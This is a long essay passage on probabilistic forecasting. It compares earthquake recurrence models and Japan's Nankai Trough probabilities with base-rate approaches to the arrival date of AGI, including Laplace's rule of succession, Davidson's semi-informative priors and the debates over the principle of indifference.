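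Nishenko's highest probability was 93%, for a magnitude 6 earthquake on the San Andreas fault, evidently the one at Parkfield, and the ten years passed without it. He gave 17 zones a chance of at least 45%. His probabilities for those zones implied about ten qualifying earthquakes, but one catalogue lists three and the other lists only one. A magnitude 8.3 earthquake in October 1994 struck a zone in the Kuril Islands to which he had given 1% or less. His ranking of the zones looks respectable if three of the five qualifying earthquakes fell in the 17 zones, but not if only one did, so the test is much better evidence about the overall level of the probabilities than about which zones were the most dangerous.

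Kagan and Jackson trace the excess to three errors. Nishenko chose some zones because they had produced two or more earthquakes in recent centuries, so he was more likely to include zones that had been unusually active by chance. He also left out the quiet time before the first known earthquake and after the last. If a zone has earthquakes in years 60 and 100 of a 200-year record, the only complete interval is 40 years, but the full record averages one earthquake per century. Finally, he assumed that each zone releases all its movement in earthquakes of one size, but smaller and larger ones release a good deal of it.

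When Rong and colleagues also accepted earthquakes up to half a magnitude smaller, twelve or thirteen qualified, and Nishenko's forecast passed the test on the total number. It still failed the test on which zones broke. The constant-rate model remained the better of the two, but it also failed one of these tests. Rong and colleagues do not regard it as proven and think clustering describes the Pacific better than either a constant rate or a cycle. In earlier work, Kagan and Jackson had looked at pairs of nearby earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more and found that the most common time between them was close to zero. Rong and colleagues therefore consider it dangerously misleading that the Brownian passage time model gives a near-zero probability of another earthquake just after one has happened.

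The two sides are partly talking about different things. A renewal model describes one section of fault, but the average green zone covered about 105,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Two large earthquakes in the same zone may have broken different sections, so the first need not have reset the section that broke in the second, though either could damage a town in the zone.

### Regular cycles in selected data

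Kagan, Jackson and Geller think seismologists came to believe in regular cycles by choosing examples that looked regular. Their main example is Parkfield, whose six earthquakes researchers assembled from several kinds of catalogue without clear rules for what to include. A Californian seismic network had recorded only two of the six. Kagan and his co-authors looked at every earthquake that instruments recorded in the Parkfield area between 1967 and 2005, and found that the sizes followed the Gutenberg–Richter relation, the standard rule that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. There was no surplus at magnitude 6, as there should have been if Parkfield had a characteristic earthquake.

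Selection is hard to avoid when a researcher already has the data, because so much can be adjusted to fit it. Even a circle on a map has three adjustable numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius. People who search past earthquake records for patterns can usually find equally striking ones in completely random simulations. Kagan, Jackson and Geller therefore accept past records as a source of hypotheses, but want to test those hypotheses on earthquakes that haven't happened yet. They give Nishenko "enormous credit" for making a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong.

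They also argue that the mistake does harm. Anyone who assumes that a fault section has a largest, characteristic earthquake will tend to underestimate the earthquakes that occur when several sections break together. The 2004 Sumatra and 2011 Tohoku earthquakes both ran through boundaries where seismologists had expected ruptures to stop. A belief in cycles can also make people feel safe just after a large earthquake, when the chance of another is higher than usual.

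### Evidence for regular faults

The critics concede that some faults look regular. Geologists dig trenches across a fault and date the layers of sediment that it has broken, which can extend the earthquake record back by thousands of years. Some of the resulting earthquake sequences look quasi-periodic, meaning roughly regular, and do not fit a constant rate. Sequences at other sites look irregular. Kagan, Jackson and Geller warn that some short sequences from a random process will look regular too. Geologists may also count two earthquakes that were close together in time as one, which makes the record seem more regular than the earthquakes were.

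These are good reasons for caution about any single trench, but they don't show that every fault is irregular. The Pacific tests averaged over many plate boundaries, so they could easily have missed regular behaviour on a minority of faults. The 37 repeating sequences that Ellsworth and colleagues collected had an average aperiodicity well below 1, the value for a constant rate, though short records bias such estimates downwards.

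Other researchers still model the build-up of strain but don't assume that earthquakes recur in a regular cycle. Salditch, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake supercycles and Long-Term Fault Memory*, note that long records often show bursts of large earthquakes separated by calmer periods, which the usual models describe poorly. They simulated 50,000 years of earthquakes on one fault, using the same kind of partial-reset model as Neely and colleagues, and looked at windows of 1,300 years, about as much history as a geologist might have. Some windows looked regular and others looked clustered, although the fault's properties never changed. In Northwestern University's *Forecasting earthquakes that get off schedule* (2023), seismologist Seth Stein likens the usual approach to judging a sports team by its last game and its long-term average, and says it helps to look at other recent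 games too.

The choice of model makes a practical difference. *A New Earthquake Recurrence Model* (Neely, Salditch and colleagues, 2023), presented to seismologists, includes an application in which the thirty-year earthquake probability is about 60% higher than in other models. *The Generalized Long-Term Fault Memory Model and Applications to Paleoseismic Records* (Neely, Salditch and colleagues, 2024) applies a more general version of the model to dated records of past earthquakes. In Temblor's *Remembering past earthquakes improves earthquake forecasts*, the geologist Chris Goldfinger welcomed the approach but added that nobody knows why earthquakes cluster on faults.

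A model with partial resets is more physically plausible than one in which every earthquake resets the fault completely. It is also harder to refute, because it is compatible with regular, clustered and nearly random records. A good fit to known earthquakes is the kind of evidence that misled seismologists at Parkfield. Kagan, Jackson and Geller estimate that a decisive test usually takes 15 to 20 earthquakes. If a forecaster applied the model to thirty faults that each break every 150 years on average, one earthquake would occur about every five years, and fifteen would take about 75 years.

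### Two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

Japan's government has had to publish earthquake probabilities without waiting for such a test. The Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, has produced at least nine very large earthquakes since 684, the latest in 1946. The government estimates that a magnitude 9 earthquake there could kill up to 298,000 people. For years its Earthquake Research Committee published a single headline probability of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake there within thirty years, which rose from 60–70% in 2013 to "about 80%" by January 2025.

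The figure rose because the model's estimate depends on the time since the 1946 earthquake. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *長期評価の地震発生確率値について* (2025), a note for the public, explained that the last change, from "70–80%" to "about 80%", reflected an increase of about one percentage point and rounding.

The high figure depended on historical documents from Murotsu, a small port in Kochi Prefecture, that record how far the ground there rose in each of the last three great earthquakes. The committee treated this uplift as a measure of slip and applied the time-predictable model, in which a larger slip means a longer wait until the next earthquake. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), the official summary of the revision, gives the latest estimates.

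| Earthquake | Uplift at Murotsu | Standard deviation | Wait until the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1707 | 1.83 m | 0.51 m | 147 years |
| 1854 | 1.13 m | 0.52 m | about 91 years |
| 1946 | 1.02 m | 0.06 m | 78 years so far in January 2025 |

Both completed waits come to about 80 years per metre of uplift. At that rate, an uplift of 1.02 metres implies a wait of 82 years and an earthquake around 2029. The dates alone instead suggest the 2060s, because the six earthquakes since 1361, the period for which the committee thinks the record is complete, are 117 years apart on average.

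A line through two points is weak support for an 80% probability, and the points are uncertain. If the 1707 uplift was one standard deviation below the estimate, at 1.32 metres, that earthquake would imply 112 years per metre and a wait of about 114 years after 1946. The committee's old calculation ignored this uncertainty. Critics also asked why Nankai alone had a special model, when the committee used the ordinary Brownian passage time model for most other offshore earthquakes. In 2013 that model had given 10–30% for Nankai, but the committee reported this only in the explanatory notes and never updated it.

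The committee revised the forecast on 26 September 2025, after Hashimoto and colleagues had put error margins on the 1707 uplift. It combined the time-predictable and Brownian passage time models into one, in which strain accumulates unevenly and each earthquake releases an amount that depends on its size. It ran 100,000 calculations to allow for uncertainty in the data and the model's parameters, and got a probability of "about 60–90% or higher". The ordinary Brownian passage time model, using only the earthquakes' dates, gave 20–50%. Each range covers only the middle 70% of that model's results, so even someone who fully trusts one model should leave a 30% chance that the right figure is outside its range.

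The committee printed both ranges in the main text because it could not say which model was scientifically better. Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) says it would be wrong to combine them into "20–90%" because they come from separate calculations. A single range would also hide that most of the gap comes from one decision, whether to trust the port data. The San Francisco Bay working group had faced a similar choice and averaged its models, using members' votes to set the weights. Averaging gives planners a single number, but the Japanese committee had no scientific basis for choosing weights.

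The committee preferred that officials tell residents the earthquake was in Rank III, the highest of the three danger ranks, which starts at 26%. It put both results in that rank, although the lower range begins at 20%. If officials needed a number, the committee advised them to stress the higher range, on the principle of acting when in doubt. It added that existing disaster plans were still valid because the old 80% figure lies inside that range.

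This advice was partly about how people would react to the figures. *広報検討部会（第８回）における主なご指摘概要と対応の方向性案*, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's record of comments from its communications panel, includes the concern that people had got used to 80% and would think the danger had fallen if they saw the lower figure. The panel suggested giving the higher figure and citing precaution as the reason. That is a defensible rule for deciding how much to prepare, since the harm from preparing too little could be enormous. But it is not evidence that the higher probability is correct, and a resident who hears only "60–90% or higher" could easily assume that the figure is correct.

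Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the large discrepancy "extremely confusing" and asked the national government to explain it more clearly, Tokyo Weekender reported. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared the wider range would make residents less careful about preparing. Officials in Wakayama Prefecture said they couldn't predict how people would react, and those in Kochi expected to focus on the higher figure. Naoshi Hirata, who chairs the committee, told reporters the earthquake might be more than thirty years away or might come within a year, according to The Japan Times. By July 2026, the summary of South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026) gave only the higher range as the government's estimate.

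### From a mechanism to a forecast

The failed forecasts do not refute elastic rebound. Jackson and Kagan (2011), in *Characteristic earthquakes and seismic gaps*, call it "virtually unassailable" that earthquakes release strain built up over a long time. They reject the simple gap models based on this theory, and say that nobody has yet stated the modified versions in a form that can be rigorously tested. Reid himself suggested in 1910 that strain measurements might show when the next earthquake would come, but he left this out when he restated the theory a year later.

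To calculate a probability from the mechanism, a forecaster also has to know how much strain the fault can hold, how much the last earthquake released, how much the fault releases by slipping without an earthquake, and whether earthquakes elsewhere have changed the load. To estimate a constant rate, the forecaster needs only a count of past earthquakes. Nishenko's forecast for the Pacific did worse than one that ignored the build-up of strain, because errors in the extra quantities outweighed the benefit of a sound mechanism. A forecaster who derives the date of AGI from growing computing power also relies on a build-up, but will never have repeated arrivals of AGI to test the forecast against.

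## The view that decades without AGI set the odds

Seismologists can estimate a constant rate of earthquakes by dividing the number of past earthquakes by the length of the record. The same method gives a rate of zero for AGI, which hasn't arrived in about 70 years of research. But the estimate would also be zero after three years of failure or three hundred, and a search that has failed so far may still succeed. Some forecasters still think the length of the search is the best place to start. They use a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised two centuries ago, or a modern version of it, to turn 70 years of failure into a probability above zero.

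### What 70 years of failure rule out

AI researchers usually date their field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. If each year of research had a 10% chance of producing AGI, the chance of failing for 70 years in a row would be 0.9^70, or about 1 in 1,600. It would be 49% at 1% a year and 93% at 0.1% a year. The failures are therefore strong evidence against a rate of 10%, but only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%.

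A forecaster can use this evidence without a theory of intelligence. Judging how far today's systems are from AGI means deciding which abilities matter and how hard the missing ones will be to build. Experts disagree about both, but much less about how long the field has been trying. Anyone who expects AGI soon simply because talented people are working on it also has to explain why talented people failed to build it in the previous 70 years.

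*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes a more general reason to take age seriously. The Lindy effect is a tendency for things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Weak books go out of print early, so the old ones that remain are mostly robust, even if no book becomes more robust with age. Research problems plausibly follow the same pattern, because researchers solve the easy ones early and those still open after 70 years are mostly hard. Someone who knew only each problem's age should expect to wait longer for AGI than for the solution to a problem posed last year.

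### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. His answer is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a probability for each possibility and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes his answer as the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of reasoning after Bayes's own.

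For AGI, treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance q of success. Laplace's starting assumption is that every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. The average over all values of q is:

∫₀¹ (1 − q)^n dq = 1 / (n + 1)

The chance that the next m trials also fail is the chance of n + m failures divided by the chance of n failures:

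P(no success in the next m trials) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With m = 1, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. After 70 failed years, it gives a 1 in 72 chance of AGI next year, or 1.4%. The chance over the next ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an online explainer, derives the rule with billiard balls instead of an integral. Someone rolls a ball across a table and marks where it stops. They then roll another ball for each year of research, and a ball that stops left of the mark counts as a success. After 70 failures, the marked ball is the leftmost of 71. The next ball is equally likely to take any of 72 places in the order, and only one of them is left of the mark.

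Philosophers dispute whether ignorance can justify treating every value of q as equally likely. Even if it can, the assumption has consequences for AGI that are hard to accept.

### Too much optimism in 1956

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, rejects the rule for AGI mainly for this reason. Someone using it at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The one-year figure was too high even before anyone had seen AI fail, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, published the report to help it plan its work on the risks of advanced AI.

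The early optimism still inflates today's figure. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived already. A forecaster who began with sensible doubts would add the 70 years without AGI to those doubts and arrive at a lower probability.

The length of a trial also affects the answer, although it shouldn't. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance whether it lasts a month or two years. The chance of AGI in the first ten years would therefore have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

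### Davidson's general rule

Davidson keeps the repeated trials and the constant, unknown chance of success, but lets the forecaster choose where to start. In his rule, p is the first-trial probability, n is the number of failures so far, and v is a number of "virtual successes", which controls how strongly the forecaster holds her initial view:

chance of success on the next trial = v / (v/p + n)

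With p = 1/300 and v = 1, the forecaster starts as if she had already seen 300 trials, one of them successful. Each real failure adds one trial. After 70 failures, her chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or 0.27%. The chance that the next ten years pass without AGI is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 369/379, so the chance of AGI within ten years is about 2.6%.

Laplace's rule is the special case in which p = 1/2 and v = 1. Davidson calls his version a semi-informative prior because he sets the inputs using common sense and rough historical comparisons, without any detailed study of AI. The table shows the effect of varying p while v stays at 1.

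| First-trial probability | Time to reach a 50% chance, judged from the start | AGI in the first 10 years | AGI in the next 10 years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy failures should greatly change the mind of someone who started with Laplace's odds, but they barely affect someone who started at 1/300, because she never expected AGI by now. Davidson argues that the failures cannot by themselves justify a very low probability of AGI soon, though people sometimes argue that they do. Anyone who gives AGI a 1% chance in the next decade or so must have thought from the start that it would probably take many centuries.

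Neither rule allows for the possibility that AGI will never arrive, so a forecaster has to add it separately. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and puts the other 80% on Laplace's rule. After 70 failures, she should be 95% sure it is impossible. If she puts the 80% on Davidson's rule with p = 1/300 instead, the figure rises only to 24%. Davidson sees jumps as large as the one from 20% to 95% as a strong reason to keep p below 1/20.

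The number of virtual successes, v, matters less than p unless v is extreme. A forecaster who starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures would drop to 1/600 if v were 0.1, 1/150 if v were 1 and 1/105 if v were 10. Davidson thinks the fall to 1/600 is much too large, because 50 failures are unsurprising at 1% a year. He also thinks a forecaster who knows so little about the difficulty of AGI should drop below 1/105. He prefers values of v from 0.5 to 1.

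The forecaster also has to choose when to start counting failures. Davidson mainly used 1956. With p = 1/300 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, this gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He also tried starting in 2000, around when $1 billion could first buy roughly the computing power of a human brain, and got 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, since people have arguably been trying to automate their work for that long, would add nearly 7,000 failures and cut the chance to 0.22%. But that counts every year equally, and technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted for only about 140 to 220 trials, and the chance was close to 3%.

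### Where the first-trial probability comes from

To estimate p, which has the largest effect on the result, Davidson compares AGI with four groups of past or possible achievements, known as reference classes. He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. His optimistic estimate of p from this group is 1/50, which gives even odds of success within about 50 years. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so his conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance within a century.

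Notable mathematical conjectures offer better data but a weaker analogy to AGI. The research group AI Impacts estimated that mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of resolving a given open conjecture in the next year of research. Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He uses the other two groups to set an upper limit on p. If only two technological developments in history have transformed work and society as AGI might, p should be below about 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were also trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society. If p were much above 1/100 for each of them, the same method would predict implausibly many technological revolutions each decade.

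Davidson settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for p, with 1/300 as his best guess. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, describes the reference classes and the adjustments for other kinds of trial as the most important part of the framework. Davidson also chose p after 64 years without AGI. If knowing this led him to choose a lower value, he counted the same evidence twice, because his formula also lowers the odds for those 64 years of failure.

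### Counting research and computing power

A year in which thousands of people worked on AI should probably count for more than one in which a few dozen did. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work required. Before adjusting for failed trials, this definition makes doubling the total from 1,000 to 2,000 about as likely to produce AGI as doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000.

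A field whose total grows by the same percentage every year gets the same number of trials each year, and a faster-growing field gets more. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson treats this as normal growth. AI research, judging by published papers, grew by about 11% a year, so it gets about 2.5 times as many trials. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 normal years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure. If AI research kept growing at this rate, the chance for the next ten years would rise from 2.6% to 5%.

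Davidson also treats each 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop a single AI system as a trial. To set the odds for these trials, he has to compare growth in computing power with growth in research. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing power. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power.

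This gave about a 10% chance by 2036. He raised it to 15% after including estimates based on the human brain and on evolution, some of which start counting failures so late that they include very few. These results depend heavily on how much companies will spend on computing power and how fast its price will fall, so they have much in common with forecasts based on growing inputs.

### Eight per cent by 2036

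For his overall estimate in 2021, Davidson initially gave a weight of 30% to each kind of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight towards the options that made 64 years of failure less surprising. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100. More sceptical inputs lowered the 2036 figure to 1%, and more aggressive ones raised it to 18%. By AGI he meant AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

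Davidson also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. The drop comes partly from the shorter time left before 2036 and partly from five more years of failure to build AGI.

Both figures are far below those of forecasters who follow AI closely, such as Kokotajlo, whose median for a stricter version of AGI is 2030. Most of the gap comes from differences in the evidence used. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and heard only how much research and computing power went into AI each year and whether AGI had arrived. This person would not know that AI models can now hold a conversation or perform at the level of an olympiad gold medallist. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to be revised with other evidence. In 2021 he thought the evidence he had left out made AGI less likely in the next few years, because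 the best systems were far less capable than AGI. That argument is much weaker now that some researchers think AGI has already arrived.

Another objection is that researchers build on earlier work, so the chance of success cannot have been the same in 1957 as it is now. Davidson tested this with models in which AGI requires several independent achievements, holding the chance of success in the first century at the value implied by p = 1/300. Requiring two achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%, because AGI became less likely in the early years and more likely later.

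The effect is small because these models assume no knowledge of how many achievements remain. In another example, Davidson gave each achievement the generous odds given by Laplace's rule. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 20% if one achievement remained and 0.8% if three did. Good evidence about what today's systems still lack could therefore easily matter more than how many years researchers have been trying.

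### Removing the length of a trial

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) solves the problem of choosing a trial length. In its example, a region has gone ten years without an earthquake. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial, applies Laplace's rule and gets a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake. Her assistant treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 52%.

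Sevilla and Erdil let the trials become shorter and shorter, which leads to a Poisson model with an unknown rate. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing happens in the next t years is:

P = 1 / (1 + t/T)

For AGI, with T = 70 and t = 10, this is 87.5%, so the chance of arrival within ten years is 12.5%. Laplace's rule with one-year trials gave almost the same answer because one-year trials already divide the 70 years quite finely. Under the new rule, the median further wait always equals the time already waited, which is 70 years for AGI. The 80% interval runs from about 8 years to 630. The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula by assuming that people observe a thing at a random point in its lifetime.

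The new rule is still too optimistic early on. After one year of AI research, it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule works badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They think Davidson's approach is better when forecasters have useful background information.

With v = 1 and p = 1/300, Davidson's rule gives the same answer as the time-invariant rule would if researchers had been failing for 299 years longer. This raises the median further wait from 70 years to 369.

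With more data on past earthquakes, competing rules can give closer estimates. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using only the last three such earthquakes, they got 62%, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 76%. Using the last 14, they got 56%, while Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave about 60%. AGI has no past arrivals that could narrow the gap between 12% and 2.6% in this way.

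Forecasters can at least test Laplace's rule on other long searches. The Measure is unceasing blog post *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs in practice* (2023) lists 206 mathematical conjectures with the year each was proposed. Its author planned to count how many of them had been resolved after three, five and ten years, and to trust the rule less if the number fell outside the rule's 99% interval. A good result would only modestly support using the rule on AGI, since building a new technology may be very different from proving a theorem.

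### A hazard that seems to fall

Under the time-invariant rule, the estimated hazard after T years without AGI is 1/T a year, which is 10% after ten years, 1.4% after 70 and 1% after 100. The estimate falls even though the rule assumes a constant hazard, just as the estimate fell for the forecaster who was unsure whether the rate was 1% or 5% a year.

Ord derives the same effect for a continuous range of rates. Suppose the hazard is a constant k, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum K. At any particular k, the chance of no event by time t is e^(−kt). The average over all values of k is:

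F(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

As t grows, this approaches 1/(Kt), and the estimated hazard approaches 1/t. Similarly, the longer a radioactive atom with an unknown half-life goes without decaying, the more reason an observer has to think it was stable all along, even though the atom itself does not become more stable. In a renewal model with known parameters, by contrast, years without AGI raise the hazard, at least at first.

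The estimate can keep falling towards zero only if the forecaster thinks the annual hazard, k, might be arbitrarily close to zero. If she is certain that k is at least 1%, her estimate will never fall below 1%, however long she waits.

Ord also shows that the estimated hazard can fall while the true hazard is rising. If the true hazard grows in proportion to time, but nobody knows how steeply, the estimate eventually approaches 2/t. After 70 years this is 2.9% a year, which is twice the estimate for a constant hazard but still falling. If the true hazard grows exponentially, the estimate does not fall towards zero. This could matter a great deal for AI, because the computing power used to develop the largest systems has grown roughly exponentially for decades.

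## Whether ignorance alone can fix a probability

Laplace's rule begins by treating every yearly chance of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The usual defence is what the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference, which says that someone with no grounds for preferring any of several possibilities should believe in each to the same degree. Each face of a die nobody has examined then gets a probability of 1/6. For a quantity that could lie anywhere in a range, such as a yearly chance the forecaster knows nothing about, equal stretches of the range get equal probability.

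The principle has had some successes. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon imagined dropping a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and every position and angle of the needle is equally likely, it crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) reports in *Indifference* that people who tried it got results in excellent agreement with the calculation. He attributes such successes to luck, because nature happened to fit the assumptions. We can test the assumptions about the needle by dropping it a thousand times, but we can't run repeated trials of AGI's arrival.

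### The cube factory

A factory makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and we know nothing else about it. What is the chance that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less? If all lengths up to 2 cm are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a 1 cm edge has a face of 1 square cm, so if all face areas up to 4 square cm are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If all volumes up to 8 cubic cm are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. These answers differ even though we know the same facts about the cubes in each case.

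A common response is that the question has no answer until someone says which quantity the probability is spread evenly over. Van Fraassen points out that this abandons the principle of indifference, which was meant to supply a probability when such information is missing.

AGI forecasters face the same choice. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive within thirty years, as soon as the largest training run reaches some unknown size, at most 10 million times today's. She expects computing power to grow tenfold every two years for the next ten years, then tenfold every ten years as money and electricity become scarce. She has no idea where in the range AGI lies, so she spreads her probability evenly. The table shows the results of three ways of doing this.

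| What she treats as equally likely | AGI within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Each calendar year | 33% | 15 years |
| Each equal amount of added computing power | 1% | 27 years |
| Each tenfold increase in computing power | 71% | 7 years |

In ten years the largest run will use 100,000 times as much computing power as today's. That is 1% of the way to 10 million times, but it covers five of the seven tenfold increases needed to get there. The first and last rows differ because growth in computing power is expected to slow, and they would agree if it grew by the same percentage every year.

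The middle row looks wrong to most people because it makes the step from 9 million to 10 million times today's computing power about as likely to produce AGI as the entire first millionfold increase. That is a good reason to reject the row, but it relies on experience of how technology improves with extra resources, so it is no longer an argument from ignorance.

### Spreading belief evenly over multiples

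The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by applying it to whole problems rather than to individual outcomes. If two people face what is essentially the same problem with the same information, they should give the same answer. Suppose one experimenter measures an unknown waiting time t in minutes and another measures it in seconds. Jaynes held that if both are completely ignorant of the time, they must use the same probability density p. A change of units from t to qt must then leave the density unchanged:

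p(t) = q × p(qt), for every positive q

The only solution is p(t) = constant/t. This gives the same probability to waits of one to two years, two to four years, and four to eight years. Statisticians call it log-uniform because it is uniform over the logarithm of t.

A log-uniform prior solves the cube problem, at least for ranges that exclude zero. If edges run from 1 to 3 cm, the chance of an edge under 2 cm is log 2 / log 3, or 63%. Face areas then run from 1 to 9 cm², and the chance of an area under 4 cm² is also 63%.

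A log-uniform prior on a hazard rate gives the same probabilities as a log-uniform prior on the average wait. Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual hazard for AGI is constant and somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, so the average wait is between 10 and 1,000 years. Treating all rates as equally likely gives a 91% chance that the rate is above 1%, while treating all average waits as equally likely gives only a 9% chance. A log-uniform prior gives 50% either way.

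But the log-uniform prior needs limits on the rate, and a forecaster who knows nothing has no basis for choosing them. If the rate could be anything above zero, the total probability would be infinite. Suppose the forecaster limits the rate to between one AGI per 10,000 years and one per year. After 70 years of failure, a log-uniform prior over these rates gives a 3% chance of AGI within ten years, compared with 12.5% if all rates were equally likely. Lowering the minimum to one per million years cuts the chance to 1.5%, and the chance approaches zero as the minimum does. The 70 years of failure don't help the forecaster choose a minimum, since all very low rates make those failures almost certain.

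Log-uniform priors can also conflict when quantities are added. Van Fraassen describes a case, worked out by Peter Milne, of a glass holding 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. A log-uniform prior over the proportion of water gives a 27% chance that at least half is water, but one over the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. Log-uniform priors agree when one quantity is a multiple or power of the other, but the proportion of water depends on the sum of the wine and water.

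Dates involve sums too, since the full length of the search for AGI is the time already spent plus the remaining wait. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between one and 100 years from now. If her distribution is log-uniform over the wait from today, her median is 10 years. If it is log-uniform over the full length of the search since 1956, which would then be between 71 and 170 years, her median is 40 years from now. She could defend either distribution by appealing to ignorance of the time scale.

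### Ignorance without a probability

In *Ignorance and Indifference*, the philosopher John Norton (2008) argues that these repairs fail because no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He first questions Jaynes's argument about units. The two experimenters know how a minute relates to a second, so they know that one of them will record a number 60 times as large as the other's. Their situations are therefore not perfectly alike. This difference plausibly doesn't matter, but Jaynes needed to show that it doesn't.

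Norton then shows that even perfect symmetry leads to a contradiction. Suppose someone knows only that a number x lies between 0 and 1. They could describe the same situation using 1 − x, or using 1 − √(2x − x²). Both formulas give a number between 0 and 1, and applying either one twice returns x, so there is no reason to prefer one description over another. If the person is completely ignorant, the same probabilities should therefore apply to x and to both new numbers.

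Both formulas reverse the order of the numbers. The first turns 0.2 into 0.8 and the second turns it into 0.4, so the chance that x is below 0.2 must equal both the chance that it is above 0.8 and the chance that it is above 0.4. This is possible only if there is no probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from other numbers rules out probability in every other part of the range, so no distribution can satisfy both requirements. Jaynes had noticed a similar difficulty in the wine and water problem. In 1973 he suggested that the problem left so much unspecified that no solution could respect all the symmetries.

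Norton keeps the principle of indifference and gives up probability instead. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every claim that could be true or false, however broad. They would believe "AGI arrives in the 2030s" as much as "AGI arrives in the 2030s or 2040s", and as much as the denial of either. Probabilities cannot work like this, because the broader claim's probability is the sum of the probabilities for the two decades. It could equal the narrower claim's probability only if the 2040s had zero probability.

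This is a convincing description of complete ignorance, but few people who think about AGI are in that state. They know that ambitious technologies usually take more than a year and that researchers have been trying to build AGI since the 1950s. Norton accepts equal probabilities when someone knows enough to identify the right set of possibilities, and he would call the result a "partial ignorance prior". On this view, a forecaster can still use Laplace's rule or the log-uniform prior, but has to defend the choice with facts about AI or about technology in general.

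### A random moment in the search

Richard Gott seemed to have found a way to forecast without choosing a prior, using a formula that matches the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, retells how Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he was equally likely to be at any point in the Wall's existence. In a later article, Gott based his rule on the Copernican principle, the idea that the observer's location is not special.

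Let T be the Wall's total lifetime and A its age at the visit. There is a 50% chance that the visit falls in the middle half of the lifetime:

T/4 < A < 3T/4

If the visit comes at the start of the middle half, a quarter of the lifetime has passed and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. If it comes at the end of the middle half, the future is a third as long as the past. Gott concluded that there was a 50% chance that:

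A/3 < remaining time < 3A

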